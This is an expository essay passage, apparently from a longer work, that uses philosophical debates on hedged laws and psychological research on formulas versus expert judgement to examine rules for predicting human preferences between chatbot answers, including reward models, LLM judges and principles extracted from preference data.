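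Someone defending the rule that shorter answers are better would need a term that covers its exceptions, as "stress" does for the rule about metal bars. "Unless the extra words tell the user something they need" covers them fairly well. But as the paracetamol example showed, deciding what a user needs is most of judging the answer, whereas a physicist can check for stress without first measuring how much the bar expanded. Even if someone could state the exceptions in terms of an annotator's neurons, a developer comparing two texts could not use them.

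Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) argued that someone who asserts a law with an exception clause does not have to list the exceptions in advance. They compared the clause to a cheque, because it promises that some independent factor will explain each failure. That factor must also explain something besides the failure, so that nobody can invent it just to save the law. Someone defending a rule that favours brevity can keep this promise in the paracetamol case, because a safe dose depends on weight, and that fact explains much more than one parent's preference.

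The requirement that every exception to a law have an independent explanation is too easy to meet. Earman and Roberts consider the supposed law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. Every exception can be explained in this way, so the law meets the requirement, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. "A person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo" also qualifies as a law by this standard, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz.

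The rule that answers with an even number of words are better, other things being equal, would pass the same test. When such an answer loses, there will usually be a reason, such as a factual mistake, that also explains something else, such as a complaint from the user. So explaining a quality rule's failures one at a time does not by itself provide evidence for the rule, even if every explanation is true.

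### Whether anyone can test a hedged rule

Earman and colleagues conclude that nobody can test a hedged law. Suppose the law is that ravens are black, other things being equal, and someone catches a raven. They can't use the law to predict its colour, or even the probability that it is black, because the law doesn't specify how often other things are unequal. They could assume that other things are equal in this case. If they can check that assumption, they can write it into the law and drop the hedge. Otherwise, their prediction depends on something they can't test.

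In their view, a survey that finds most ravens are black does not change this. It supports a precise claim about how common black ravens are in some population, and they see no reason to treat it as support for a further, vaguer claim that makes no predictions of its own. They suggest that when an oncologist says smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, we take this as shorthand for a body of findings, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers. A developer could use "shorter is better, other things being equal" in the same way, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it should ask for the findings.

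Lange (2002) argues in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that an open-ended clause can have a definite meaning when people share enough background knowledge. His example is the chemical law that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, and some long-chain molecules are exceptions because their chains vary in length. Chemists who understand these cases can give good reasons for classing the mineral olivine with ruby, and nylon with the long chains. They can therefore understand "unless the compound is like one of these" and decide whether the exception applies to a new compound without first measuring the proportions.

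Lange contrasts the chemists with a man who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. He fails, and explains that he did not mean on a muddy track or with an injured leg. When he fails again, healthy and on a good track, he says that running on the third Sunday in March is relevantly similar to running on a muddy track. Nobody could have worked that out from his earlier excuses, so by this point his claim commits him to nothing.

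Earman and Roberts had objected, in response to Lange's earlier paper, that shared understanding does not keep people honest. A whole scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as the results come in, as some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. Earman and Roberts therefore wanted scientists to be able to state what a law means before testing it. Lange replies that explicit wording does not guarantee honesty either. Chemists might have written "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" and then come across DNA, which strictly speaking is neither. Nothing could have stopped them all from wrongly calling it a polymer.

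Lange is right that no wording can guarantee good faith. But writing an exception down makes bad faith easier to detect, because outsiders can compare the wording with how people later apply it. Rules of quality need this protection more than the chemical law does. Chemists know why ruby is an exception, which helps them decide how to treat olivine. People who agree that the longer paracetamol answer was better may not agree on why, and so have nothing to guide them when they judge the next long answer.

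### Laws for the exceptions

Reutlinger (2011), in *A Theory of Non-Universal Laws*, distinguishes four ways in which laws outside fundamental physics can be limited. A law might hold only at some times and places, only for some kinds of object, only in some circumstances, or only for some values of the quantities it relates. Reutlinger argues that the laws of economics and biology are limited only in the last two ways. For example, the law of demand may hold for ordinary quantities of a good but fail for thirty billion units.

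To deal with circumstances that interfere with a law, Reutlinger adopts John Stuart Mill's idea that disturbing causes have laws of their own. For example, ecologists have proposed that larger islands support more species, but a large remote island may have fewer species than a small one near the mainland. A second law, that islands farther from the mainland tend to have fewer species, explains this exception. Reutlinger argues that a law supported in this way is neither false nor empty.

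Reutlinger also requires the condition in a law to be relevant to the outcome. Some change in the condition must change the outcome in the way the law describes, while other causes stay fixed. This rules out the law about spheres, since a metal ball recast as a cube would still conduct. It should also rule out the law about even numbers of words, because adding a harmless word to an answer would rarely change anyone's verdict.

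This is the most useful of the philosophical answers for someone studying preferences, because it gives them something to do when a rule fails. If longer answers sometimes win, they can look for a second rule that predicts when, such as "prefer the answer that covers every case the user might be in". However, Reutlinger admits that some disturbances fall outside the science in question, as when a comet upsets the law of supply and economists have no law about comets. For such cases Reutlinger claims only that laws exist, known or not, and nobody can make predictions from an unknown law. This is a minor problem for economists because such disturbances are rare, but whatever interferes with the preference for brevity seems to do so every day.

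Two known rules may also conflict. Physicists know how to combine two forces on a body, but no similarly established law predicts which answer people will prefer when one is shorter and the other is more complete.

### Rules that describe only a tendency

A simpler option is to claim that the rule usually holds, rather than that it holds in every undisturbed case. Schurz reads "birds can fly, other things being equal" as "birds normally can fly", which implies that most birds can. One penguin does not refute this, but finding that most birds can't fly would. Schurz expects such laws to be reliable in biology because living things that usually failed to function normally would have died out. Schurz extends the argument to cultural evolution, so perhaps some conventions of good writing have lasted because they usually work, though this is at most a reason to count how often they do.

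On the statistical reading, "shorter is better" means that people prefer the shorter answer more often than not in some specified collection of pairs. This avoids Lange's dilemma, because the rule allows exceptions but can still be refuted by a count. It is also the kind of precise claim Earman and colleagues were willing to accept. But a tendency can be real and still be almost useless for prediction.

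Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs and tests the rule "shorter is better". The rule covers the 900 pairs (90%) in which one answer is clearly shorter, and people preferred the shorter answer in 468 of those (52%). The developer reads through the failures and adds exceptions, such as requests for an explanation, medical questions and answers that leave out a step. Eventually the rule covers only 60 pairs (6%) but is right in 57 of them (95%). To compare the two versions, the developer uses a coin toss to predict the preferred answer in every pair that a version does not cover.

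| Version of the rule | Pairs covered | Right by the rule | Expected right by coin | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without exceptions | 900 | 468 | 50 | 51.8% |
| With exceptions | 60 | 57 | 470 | 52.7% |

If a rule has coverage c and accuracy a, and a coin decides the cases it doesn't cover, the expected overall accuracy is ½ + c(a − ½). Adding exceptions raised the rule's accuracy from 52% to 95% but cut its coverage from 90% to 6%. Neither version predicts much, since the expected overall accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 52.7%.

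The narrow version may still be useful to someone who can leave the other 940 pairs to a human judge, because it reliably settles 60. The developer has also learned that length did not help predict the winner in the 840 pairs that the exceptions removed, since the shorter answer won 411 of them, or 48.9%. If the developer could find ten rules as good as this one, each covering a different 6% of the pairs, overall accuracy would be 77%, but the philosophical arguments don't show whether ten such rules exist.

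Earman and Roberts distinguish a strong and a weak test for a hedged law. The strong test requires the law to be at least approximately true in most of the cases to which people intend to apply it. The weak test requires only that the law hold under some conditions, however rare, and that nobody be able to produce violations systematically with the field's ordinary techniques. The narrow rule clearly fails the strong test if the developer meant it for all requests. The bare rule about length fails even the weak test, because anyone can make an answer shorter and worse by deleting the sentence the user most needed.

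### Who decides when the rule applies

Even with a complete list of exceptions, someone has to decide whether a given answer falls under one of them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant pointed out that a rule for making this decision would itself need applying, and so would the rule after that. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from rules. A doctor may know many rules of medicine and still fail to see which one fits the patient.

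Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about following rules, and Lange applies it to scientific laws. People can interpret a rule in several ways that agree about every past case but disagree about the next. Explaining the rule does not solve this, because people can interpret the explanation in several ways too. Suppose the rule is "prefer the shorter answer unless the longer one adds safety information", and the longer answer adds that the user should take a pill with food. The developer may explain that safety information is anything that reduces the risk of harm, but someone still has to decide whether the upset stomach that food helps prevent is a harm.

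If this regress showed that hedged rules have no content, it would show that no rule has any. Even applying "has 200 words" requires deciding whether "follow-up" is one word or two. Yet people counting the words in an answer get nearly the same total, because they have learned to count in much the same way. Lange concludes that all rules depend on background understanding, and that this is no defect so long as people can teach that understanding and discuss it when they disagree. Earman and Roberts disagree with Lange's view of laws, but they point out that "this apple is red" is a complete statement with no escape clause, even though nobody can write down everything a person must know to use the word "red". Likewise, "people preferred the shorter answer in 52% of these pairs" has definite content, although nobody has written down all the rules for using "shorter".

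The regress therefore matters more for some rules than for others. Two people working separately will nearly always agree about which answer is shorter. They will probably agree less often about what counts as safety information, and less often still about what counts as padding. Researchers have measured this agreement for LLM judges and others that apply such rules. Where agreement is low, a rule's success depends heavily on who applies it.

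### What gives a hedged rule content

A developer can avoid making excuses after a failure, as the runner did, by writing down the exceptions before looking at the choices that will test the rule. Lange has shown that a perfectly explicit list is too much to ask, but the list can end with "or something similar" as long as someone decides whether each pair of answers is an exception before learning which answer won.

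Whoever decides whether an exception applies should not know the verdict, because anyone who knows that the longer answer won will easily find some safety information in it. Prolific's researchers hid people's choices when they had conversations scored. Lange's chemists also meet this requirement, since they group a compound with ruby before measuring its proportions.

Even a reader who is blind to which answer won may apply an evaluative exception, such as "unless the extra words are worth having", to fit their own view of which answer is better. The developer can check for this by asking similar readers to guess the winner without any rule. If they guess just as well, the rule has added nothing to the readers' own judgement.

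The rule must also succeed on pairs that nobody used to write it. Suppose length makes no difference, and a developer tries 100 different sets of exceptions, each of which leaves five pairs for the rule to cover. The shorter answer has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, so about three of the 100 sets should produce a rule with a perfect record. On new pairs, those rules will be right about half the time.

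The developer who got 57 out of 60 faces the same danger, because they chose the exceptions by reading the failures. If the rule, with the same exceptions, covered about 60 of 1,000 new pairs and was right in nearly all of them, it would describe a real regularity in a small class of requests. If it were right in only 33 of the 60, the exceptions would mostly have described the old failures.

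## Formulas that combine scored attributes

When a rule favouring completeness and a rule favouring clarity support different answers, a developer could choose between them by scoring each answer on both attributes, weighting the scores and adding them up. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists tested whether such sums could replace expert judgement, and found that the experts usually did no better than the sums and often did worse.

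### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each study, experts and a formula both forecast what would happen to a group of people. According to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. Nearly all the forecasts concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

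One study followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first grades from two numbers, their rank at school and an aptitude test score. Counsellors made their own predictions using both numbers, several other tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. For men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the grades and the clerk's correlated 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the extra information and experience gave the counsellors no detectable advantage.

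Ernest Burgess used an even cruder formula on 1,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each man favoured success on parole. The formula's predictions of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, who could also set aside cases they found doubtful. Meehl acknowledged that some of the studies had tested a formula on the same people whose records were used to set its weights, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is.

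Later reviews found the same pattern. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, the formula did better in 52%, the clinicians did better in 10%, and neither did better in 38%. The formulas' lead was modest and ties were common, but even in a tie the formula has the advantage of cost, because a clerk can apply it and experts cost far more.

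Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee this result. There are few possible outcomes, both sides get the same machine-readable information, and only average accuracy counts. Suppose ten pairs of answers look identical on every recorded attribute, and people preferred the clearer answer in seven. Anyone who has only those attributes to go on must treat the ten pairs alike, and does best by choosing the clearer answer every time. If they instead state a probability p that the clearer answer wins, and the penalty is the squared error, their average penalty is

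0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

This is lowest when p is 0.7, the rate at which the clearer answer won. Either way, the best prediction depends only on past frequencies.

An expert can do better than a formula by noticing something it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to count how often experts who make such exceptions are right. In one study he reviewed, the exceptions college counsellors made after seeing a formula's forecast didn't help on average. The counsellors tended to predict less accurately than the formula, though the difference was of borderline significance.

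Recht's argument supports a table of past frequencies, which is much more complicated than a weighted sum. With ten attributes, each scored from 1 to 5, the table would need nearly ten million rows, and most would be empty. Researchers would have to test whether a weighted sum is a good enough substitute.

### A formula made from the judge

Burgess knew which men had broken parole, but a developer often has no such outcome data and must rely on the judges alone. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert, even if the formula's maker doesn't know which judgements were right.

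Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for these formulas. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than their own ratings. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

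The gain is small, but clinicians at the time believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a sum cannot represent. Goldberg's explanation was that people get tired, bored or distracted, and so may rate the same scores differently on different days.

For example, suppose an annotator values correctness twice as much as clarity, but their ratings also vary with their mood. A developer has worked out the weights from hundreds of earlier ratings, in which the moods averaged out. The annotator now rates four answers:

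| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Weighted sum | Effect of mood | Annotator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 13 | −3 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 12 | +1 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 | +2 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Suppose a careful panel ranks the answers A, B, D, C. The weighted sum agrees with the panel on five of the six pairs of answers, while the annotator's own ratings agree on only three. Both wrongly put C above D because the formula copies the annotator's weights, including any mistakes in them.

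A formula also loses whatever the judge knew that a sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates this loss from the gain in consistency:

judge's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G · Rₑ

Here accuracy means the correlation between the judge's ratings and the diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C measures whether the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that no sum captures are related to each other.

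For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The first term of the psychologist's accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, so departing from the sum lowered accuracy by about 0.07. Some of the departures were insights, so the second term adds back about 0.05, slightly less than was lost.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancelled much of the inconsistency and raised Rₛ to 0.89. The averaged ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to them. With most of the noise gone, the psychologists' insights added more accuracy than the formula's consistency did. A developer who can afford many annotators for every answer therefore has less reason to replace them with a formula, though the formula is much cheaper to use on large numbers of new answers.

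### How little the weights matter

Goldberg's formulas may have extracted each expert's wisdom and discarded the noise. Dawes (1979) tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* by comparing them with formulas that used other weights. For each of five studies, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had generated ten thousand sets of random weights, fixing only whether each attribute should raise or lower the prediction. They also put the attributes on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

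| Outcome predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

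Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. The judges' weights therefore contained little useful knowledge beyond whether each attribute should raise or lower the score. The reason is partly mathematical. If two attributes are unrelated, a sum that doubles the first still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that doubles the second. The correlation is higher when the attributes tend to rise and fall together.

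The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products. The effect of each attribute therefore depended on the others, yet a plain sum of the attributes had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. So even if a sum predicts annotators' choices well, the annotators may not be adding anything up, and quality itself may not be additive.

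The main condition for sums to work this well is that more of an attribute predicts a better outcome whatever the other attributes are. Holists about reasons deny that the features of artworks meet this condition. Regular metre and the length of an answer don't meet it. "Clarity" comes much closer, because the scorer has already considered what would be clear in this answer to this user.

### Perceiving attributes and weighing them

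Dawes concluded that experts are better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored several features of the tissue and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival.

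Meehl reported a similar result from social casework. Skilled readers of interview records rated several fairly complex factors in each case, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The readers had noticed things that mattered but failed to weigh them, since their own overall predictions had no validity and they didn't agree with one another.

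These two studies are the best psychological argument for asking annotators several narrow questions instead of one broad one. In both, the formula only combined the scores. People chose which attributes to score, knew whether each should raise or lower the result, and did the scoring from biopsies or interviews.

### Attribute scores for chatbot answers

In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA compared the two ways of questioning annotators about chatbot answers (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). In the dataset they used, people had rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one reward model to predict all five ratings, which were combined by a weighted sum into a final score, and another to predict helpfulness alone. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to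 prefer the better of two answers.

The model with five attributes scored 92.4% and the model with helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, so the other four attributes did not improve overall accuracy. They may have helped a little in the harder chat comparisons, where the five-attribute model led by 85.5% to 84.2%, but it was behind in the other three categories. The team's best model, at 94.1%, was trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on people's direct choices between answers, so more information about overall preferences helped more than the extra attributes did.

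This result counts against attribute scoring less than it seems to, because helpfulness is already close to an overall verdict. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's preferences. The experiment therefore tested whether other attributes add anything to a verdict, not whether they could replace it. Extra attributes may also help show why a model gave an answer a low score, even if they don't make the score more accurate.

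Training models on written reasons worked no better than training them on attribute ratings. Wang and colleagues' best model trained to write out the annotators' justifications before choosing an answer scored 88.1%, while a comparable model that learned only to name the preferred answer scored 90.0%. The researchers suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively from people's choices than from their explanations, though the study had fewer than 7,000 examples.

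In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (October 2025), Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues had ten LLM judges each score answers for one attribute, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or creativity. They then used 2,000 prompts with answers to learn and test ways of combining the ten scores. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in a target score that a method accounts for.

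The best single judge achieved an R² of 0.353, and the plain average of all ten judges 0.498. An additive model reached 0.575. It fits a separate curve for each attribute and adds the results, so an improvement from poor to fair clarity can count for more than one from good to excellent. A small neural network, which can also let the effect of clarity depend on truthfulness, reached 0.578, so allowing such interactions added only 0.003.

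Most of the benefit came from using ten scores instead of one. The additive model gained 0.222 over the best single judge but only 0.077 over the plain average. Even a baseline that fitted a straight line to a simple score reached 0.544. As in Dawes's studies, having the right variables to add mattered more than weighting them carefully. But the best single judge scored only one attribute. No LLM judge in the experiment was asked for an overall rating of each answer, so the results don't show whether ten attribute scores beat one overall score.

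The target scores also came from a language model, which rated each answer while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The ten judges may have predicted its ratings partly because language models share habits of judgement that people lack. An R² across answers to many different prompts doesn't measure how often the formula would pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

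When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 characters as the target, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695, slightly above the neural network's 0.690. The pooled judgements of Goldberg's psychologists were also easier to predict than those of the typical individual. A formula that predicts an average well may still predict the judgements of some people in that average poorly. For individual characters, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student.

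### What the formula leaves to the judge

The additive model can do well even if merits can ruin each other, because much of the interaction takes place when the attributes are scored, before the formula combines them. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against holism than it seems. The truthfulness judge is given a rule that is not additive, under which a single false core claim limits the score to 0.9 out of 4, however accurate the rest of the answer is. The conciseness judge has to look for redundant information, and whether a sentence about a child's weight is redundant depends on what the parent asked.

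The formula therefore resolves only part of the dilemma about neutral and evaluative words. It specifies how much each attribute counts, so other people can object that conciseness gets too much weight, but it doesn't define what makes an answer concise. Weighted rubrics for training models likewise give each criterion a written number but leave an LLM judge to decide how far an answer meets it.

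Replacing the attributes with features anyone could count would make the whole rule explicit, but would probably break the condition that more is always better. The attributes can also be the wrong ones, as they were when Prolific's researchers tested features drawn from explanations of people's choices, and adjusting the weights can't make up for what the attributes miss.

### Judgements with no outcome to check

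Meehl could tell that the counsellors were wrong by comparing their predictions with the grades the students later earned. Some chatbot answers can also be checked against facts, such as whether a program runs or whether a dose of paracetamol is safe. For these answers, a developer can test whether a formula is more accurate than the annotators.

Matters of taste occasionally have a measurable outcome too. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* describes a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and predicts those prices better than expert tasters do. But a price records what buyers will pay, and a taster can find an expensive wine dull without being wrong about its price.

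The outcome can itself be a judgement, as long as it is separate from the one being tested. In the Oregon study in Dawes's table, the outcome was professors' overall opinion of their graduate students several years after admission. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college correlated 0.48 with that opinion. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19, although that figure is based on only 23 students. A developer could similarly test whether a formula fitted to one annotator's judgements predicts a large panel's verdict better than the annotator does.

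If the only standard is the annotator's own choice, a formula can't be more accurate than the annotator, because every disagreement counts as the formula's mistake. Anyone who calls the disagreement noise is assuming that the annotator's consistent policy is closer to the truth than the choice they made that day. A panel makes this assumption easier to test, unless its members share a bias. If they all overrate confident answers, a formula fitted to their ratings will too, and more consistently than any of them.

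When an annotator rates the same tax advice differently before and after lunch, it is reasonable to assume the difference is noise. That assumption is less safe for a poem. Someone who likes a poem better on the second reading may have been in a better mood, or may have noticed something they missed the first time. A formula fitted to both ratings would average them in either case.

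## Principles extracted from recorded preferences

Dawes's formulas and the panel of ten LLM judges used attributes that somebody had chosen in advance. Researchers can instead start from the recorded choices and have a language model propose principles that would explain them. Findeis and colleagues called their method for doing this Inverse Constitutional AI. It reverses Constitutional AI, in which people first write a constitution, or set of principles, and a language model then judges outputs by it.

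### From choices to a list of principles

Findeis and colleagues look for a short list of principles, usually five, that lets an LLM judge reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. They first show a language model one preference pair at a time, with the chosen answer marked, and ask for the most likely rules behind the choice, each in ten words or fewer. They use two prompts because the model had trouble proposing both flattering and unflattering rules with only one. In one of the two, they tell the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, whether or not that is true.

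This produces many principles, some nearly identical, so the researchers group them by similarity and keep one from each group at random. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant. The researchers compare these votes with the recorded choices, drop principles that don't help or that cover less than a tenth of the pairs, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top few. Finally, an LLM judge uses the list to predict which answers people chose in new pairs.

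In one study, the team used the first steps to look for biases. They picked out suspicious principles by hand and tested them on about 13,000 choices, mostly from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The table gives each principle's coverage and accuracy.

| "Select the response that..." | Arena coverage | Arena accuracy | PRISM coverage | PRISM accuracy |
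|---|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 11.4% | 57.1% | 31.2% | 49.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| is too general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.1% | 26.1% |

A principle's usefulness depends on how many pairs it covers as well as how accurate it is. The numbered-list principle is the most accurate, but someone who applied it to PRISM and tossed a coin for the pairs it doesn't cover could expect to get only 53.8% right. The length principle is much less accurate but would get 57.5% because it covers nearly every pair. The vagueness principle predicts better when reversed, since people chose the less vague answer about three times in four. The neutrality principle holds in one dataset, but its reverse holds in the other.

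The length principle is oddly worded. Calling an answer too long is a complaint, so if the model had applied the principle literally, people should have tended to reject the answers it picked. But the model marked the principle as relevant to 97% of pairs and evidently chose whichever answer was longer. Findeis and colleagues therefore measured a neutral rule about length, despite the principle's evaluative wording.

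Even the method's stock example, "select the more polite output", fits some datasets better than others. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures how strongly such traits are associated with being preferred, gives politeness a score of 0.15 in PRISM and 0.14 in another dataset, MultiPref. In general Arena data the score is 0.01, which is indistinguishable from no relation. Verbosity has a positive score in all three datasets, but the score is twice as high in MultiPref as in Arena.

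### Whether the list or the judge makes the prediction

The final step tests a list of principles and a judge together. Findeis and colleagues extracted such lists, which they call constitutions, from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a dataset of answers to instructions, and tested them on 65 other pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched people's majority choice in 68.5% of the new pairs when given a constitution, and in 72.6% when given none and simply asked for the better answer.

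So the list didn't help, and may have done slight harm. This isn't surprising, because GPT-4o had already learned in training what people tend to like, and the researchers had written the judge's prompt so that the model would use that knowledge to fill gaps in the constitution. The 68.5% figure is therefore no evidence that the five principles captured people's standards, since the judge could have reached it while ignoring most of them.

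The researchers tested whether a list of principles can change a judge's verdicts by reversing every choice in the data, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o on its own matched 26.9% of the reversed choices. With constitutions extracted from the reversed data, it matched 66.4%, which it couldn't have done by relying on its usual preferences. With principles picked at random from the candidates, without testing or filtering, it matched only 40.8%. A rule that plausibly explains one choice often fails to predict others, as with the explanations that failed Prolific's blind test.

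However, the list may have given the judge very little information. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles are enough to make a model take on an opposite persona and reverse its verdicts even on pairs that none of the principles cover. Reversing all of GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts would have scored 72.3%, better than any of the constitutions did on average. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 39.5% with the constitutions that GPT-4o had written, 27 points lower than GPT-4o did with the same constitutions.

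An artificial dataset of 30 pairs offers a cleaner test. The researchers created it from three arbitrary rules, which favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 37.8% of these choices on its own and 86.7% with constitutions extracted from the pairs. Neither the model's default preferences nor reversing all of them would explain that result, although the researchers tested the constitutions on the same pairs. The method can recover simple rules from choices based on them, but this test does not show whether people's choices come from such rules.

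### Three jobs and a tied vote

Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that a single language model often does in this procedure. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator (here a model, not a person) applies each principle to each pair and votes for one answer or neither. An executor then turns the list of principles, or the votes, into a decision.

Much can depend on the executor. Suppose a developer has measured the accuracy of three principles on earlier pairs, and the new pair is the short and the long answer about paracetamol.

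| Principle | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that considers the user's circumstances | 70% | Longer answer |
| Prefer the answer that commits to one recommendation | 60% | Shorter answer |
| Prefer the shorter answer | 55% | Shorter answer |

The shorter answer wins a majority vote by two to one, but an executor that follows the most accurate applicable principle chooses the longer one. The developer could also treat the votes as independent evidence and multiply the odds. The first principle gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, in favour of the longer answer. The other two together give 1.50 × 1.22, or 1.83, in favour of the shorter one, so the longer answer wins narrowly. However, the two principles that favour the shorter answer aren't fully independent, because short answers tend to give one recommendation, which is a reason to give them less weight.

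An LLM judge would probably choose the longer answer too, perhaps because the shorter one is dangerous. The verdict would be right and would look like a success for the constitution, even though none of the three principles mentions danger.

### How far executors and models disagree

Clifford and colleagues tested several executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval, and 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs from each of the other two. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) each did all three jobs for each dataset, giving 18 combinations. The researchers built each list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

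With the original method's principles, the LLM judges matched 64.5% of people's choices in the test pairs and the majority votes matched 60.7%. The judges and the votes agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The figures therefore imply that the judges alone were right in about 15% of all pairs and the votes alone in about 11%, so using the judges instead of the votes gained more correct decisions than it lost.

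Results on the training pairs support the same conclusion. The majority vote matched 69.5% of choices on those pairs and the judge matched 66.4%. On new pairs, the vote's accuracy fell by nearly nine percentage points and the judge's by only two. The researchers had chosen the principles to suit the vote on the training pairs, so some drop was likely. The judge's accuracy probably fell less because much of it came from the model's own ability to assess quality, which the researchers had not fitted to those pairs.

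Many of the principles were also very narrow. In one of the AlpacaEval combinations, the selected principles were right, on average, in 88% of the training pairs they covered, but the median principle covered only about two of the 520 pairs. On new pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%, and the median principle covered none. A rule such as "select the response that includes more specific hashtags" can be right in every training pair it covers because it covers so few. The developer who kept adding exceptions to "shorter is better" risked the same problem.

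Very different lists can also predict preferences about equally well. Clifford and colleagues picked out two lists that different models had extracted from PRISM, because judges using them had similar accuracy on new pairs, 65.7% and 66.0%. One list favours answers that understand the user's concern, stay in character and describe meals in more detail. The other favours answers that invite the user to say more, give practical advice about cash flow and don't bring up past recipe failures. Two people who each read a different list would get different ideas of what the annotators cared about, and the accuracy figures would not show who was right.

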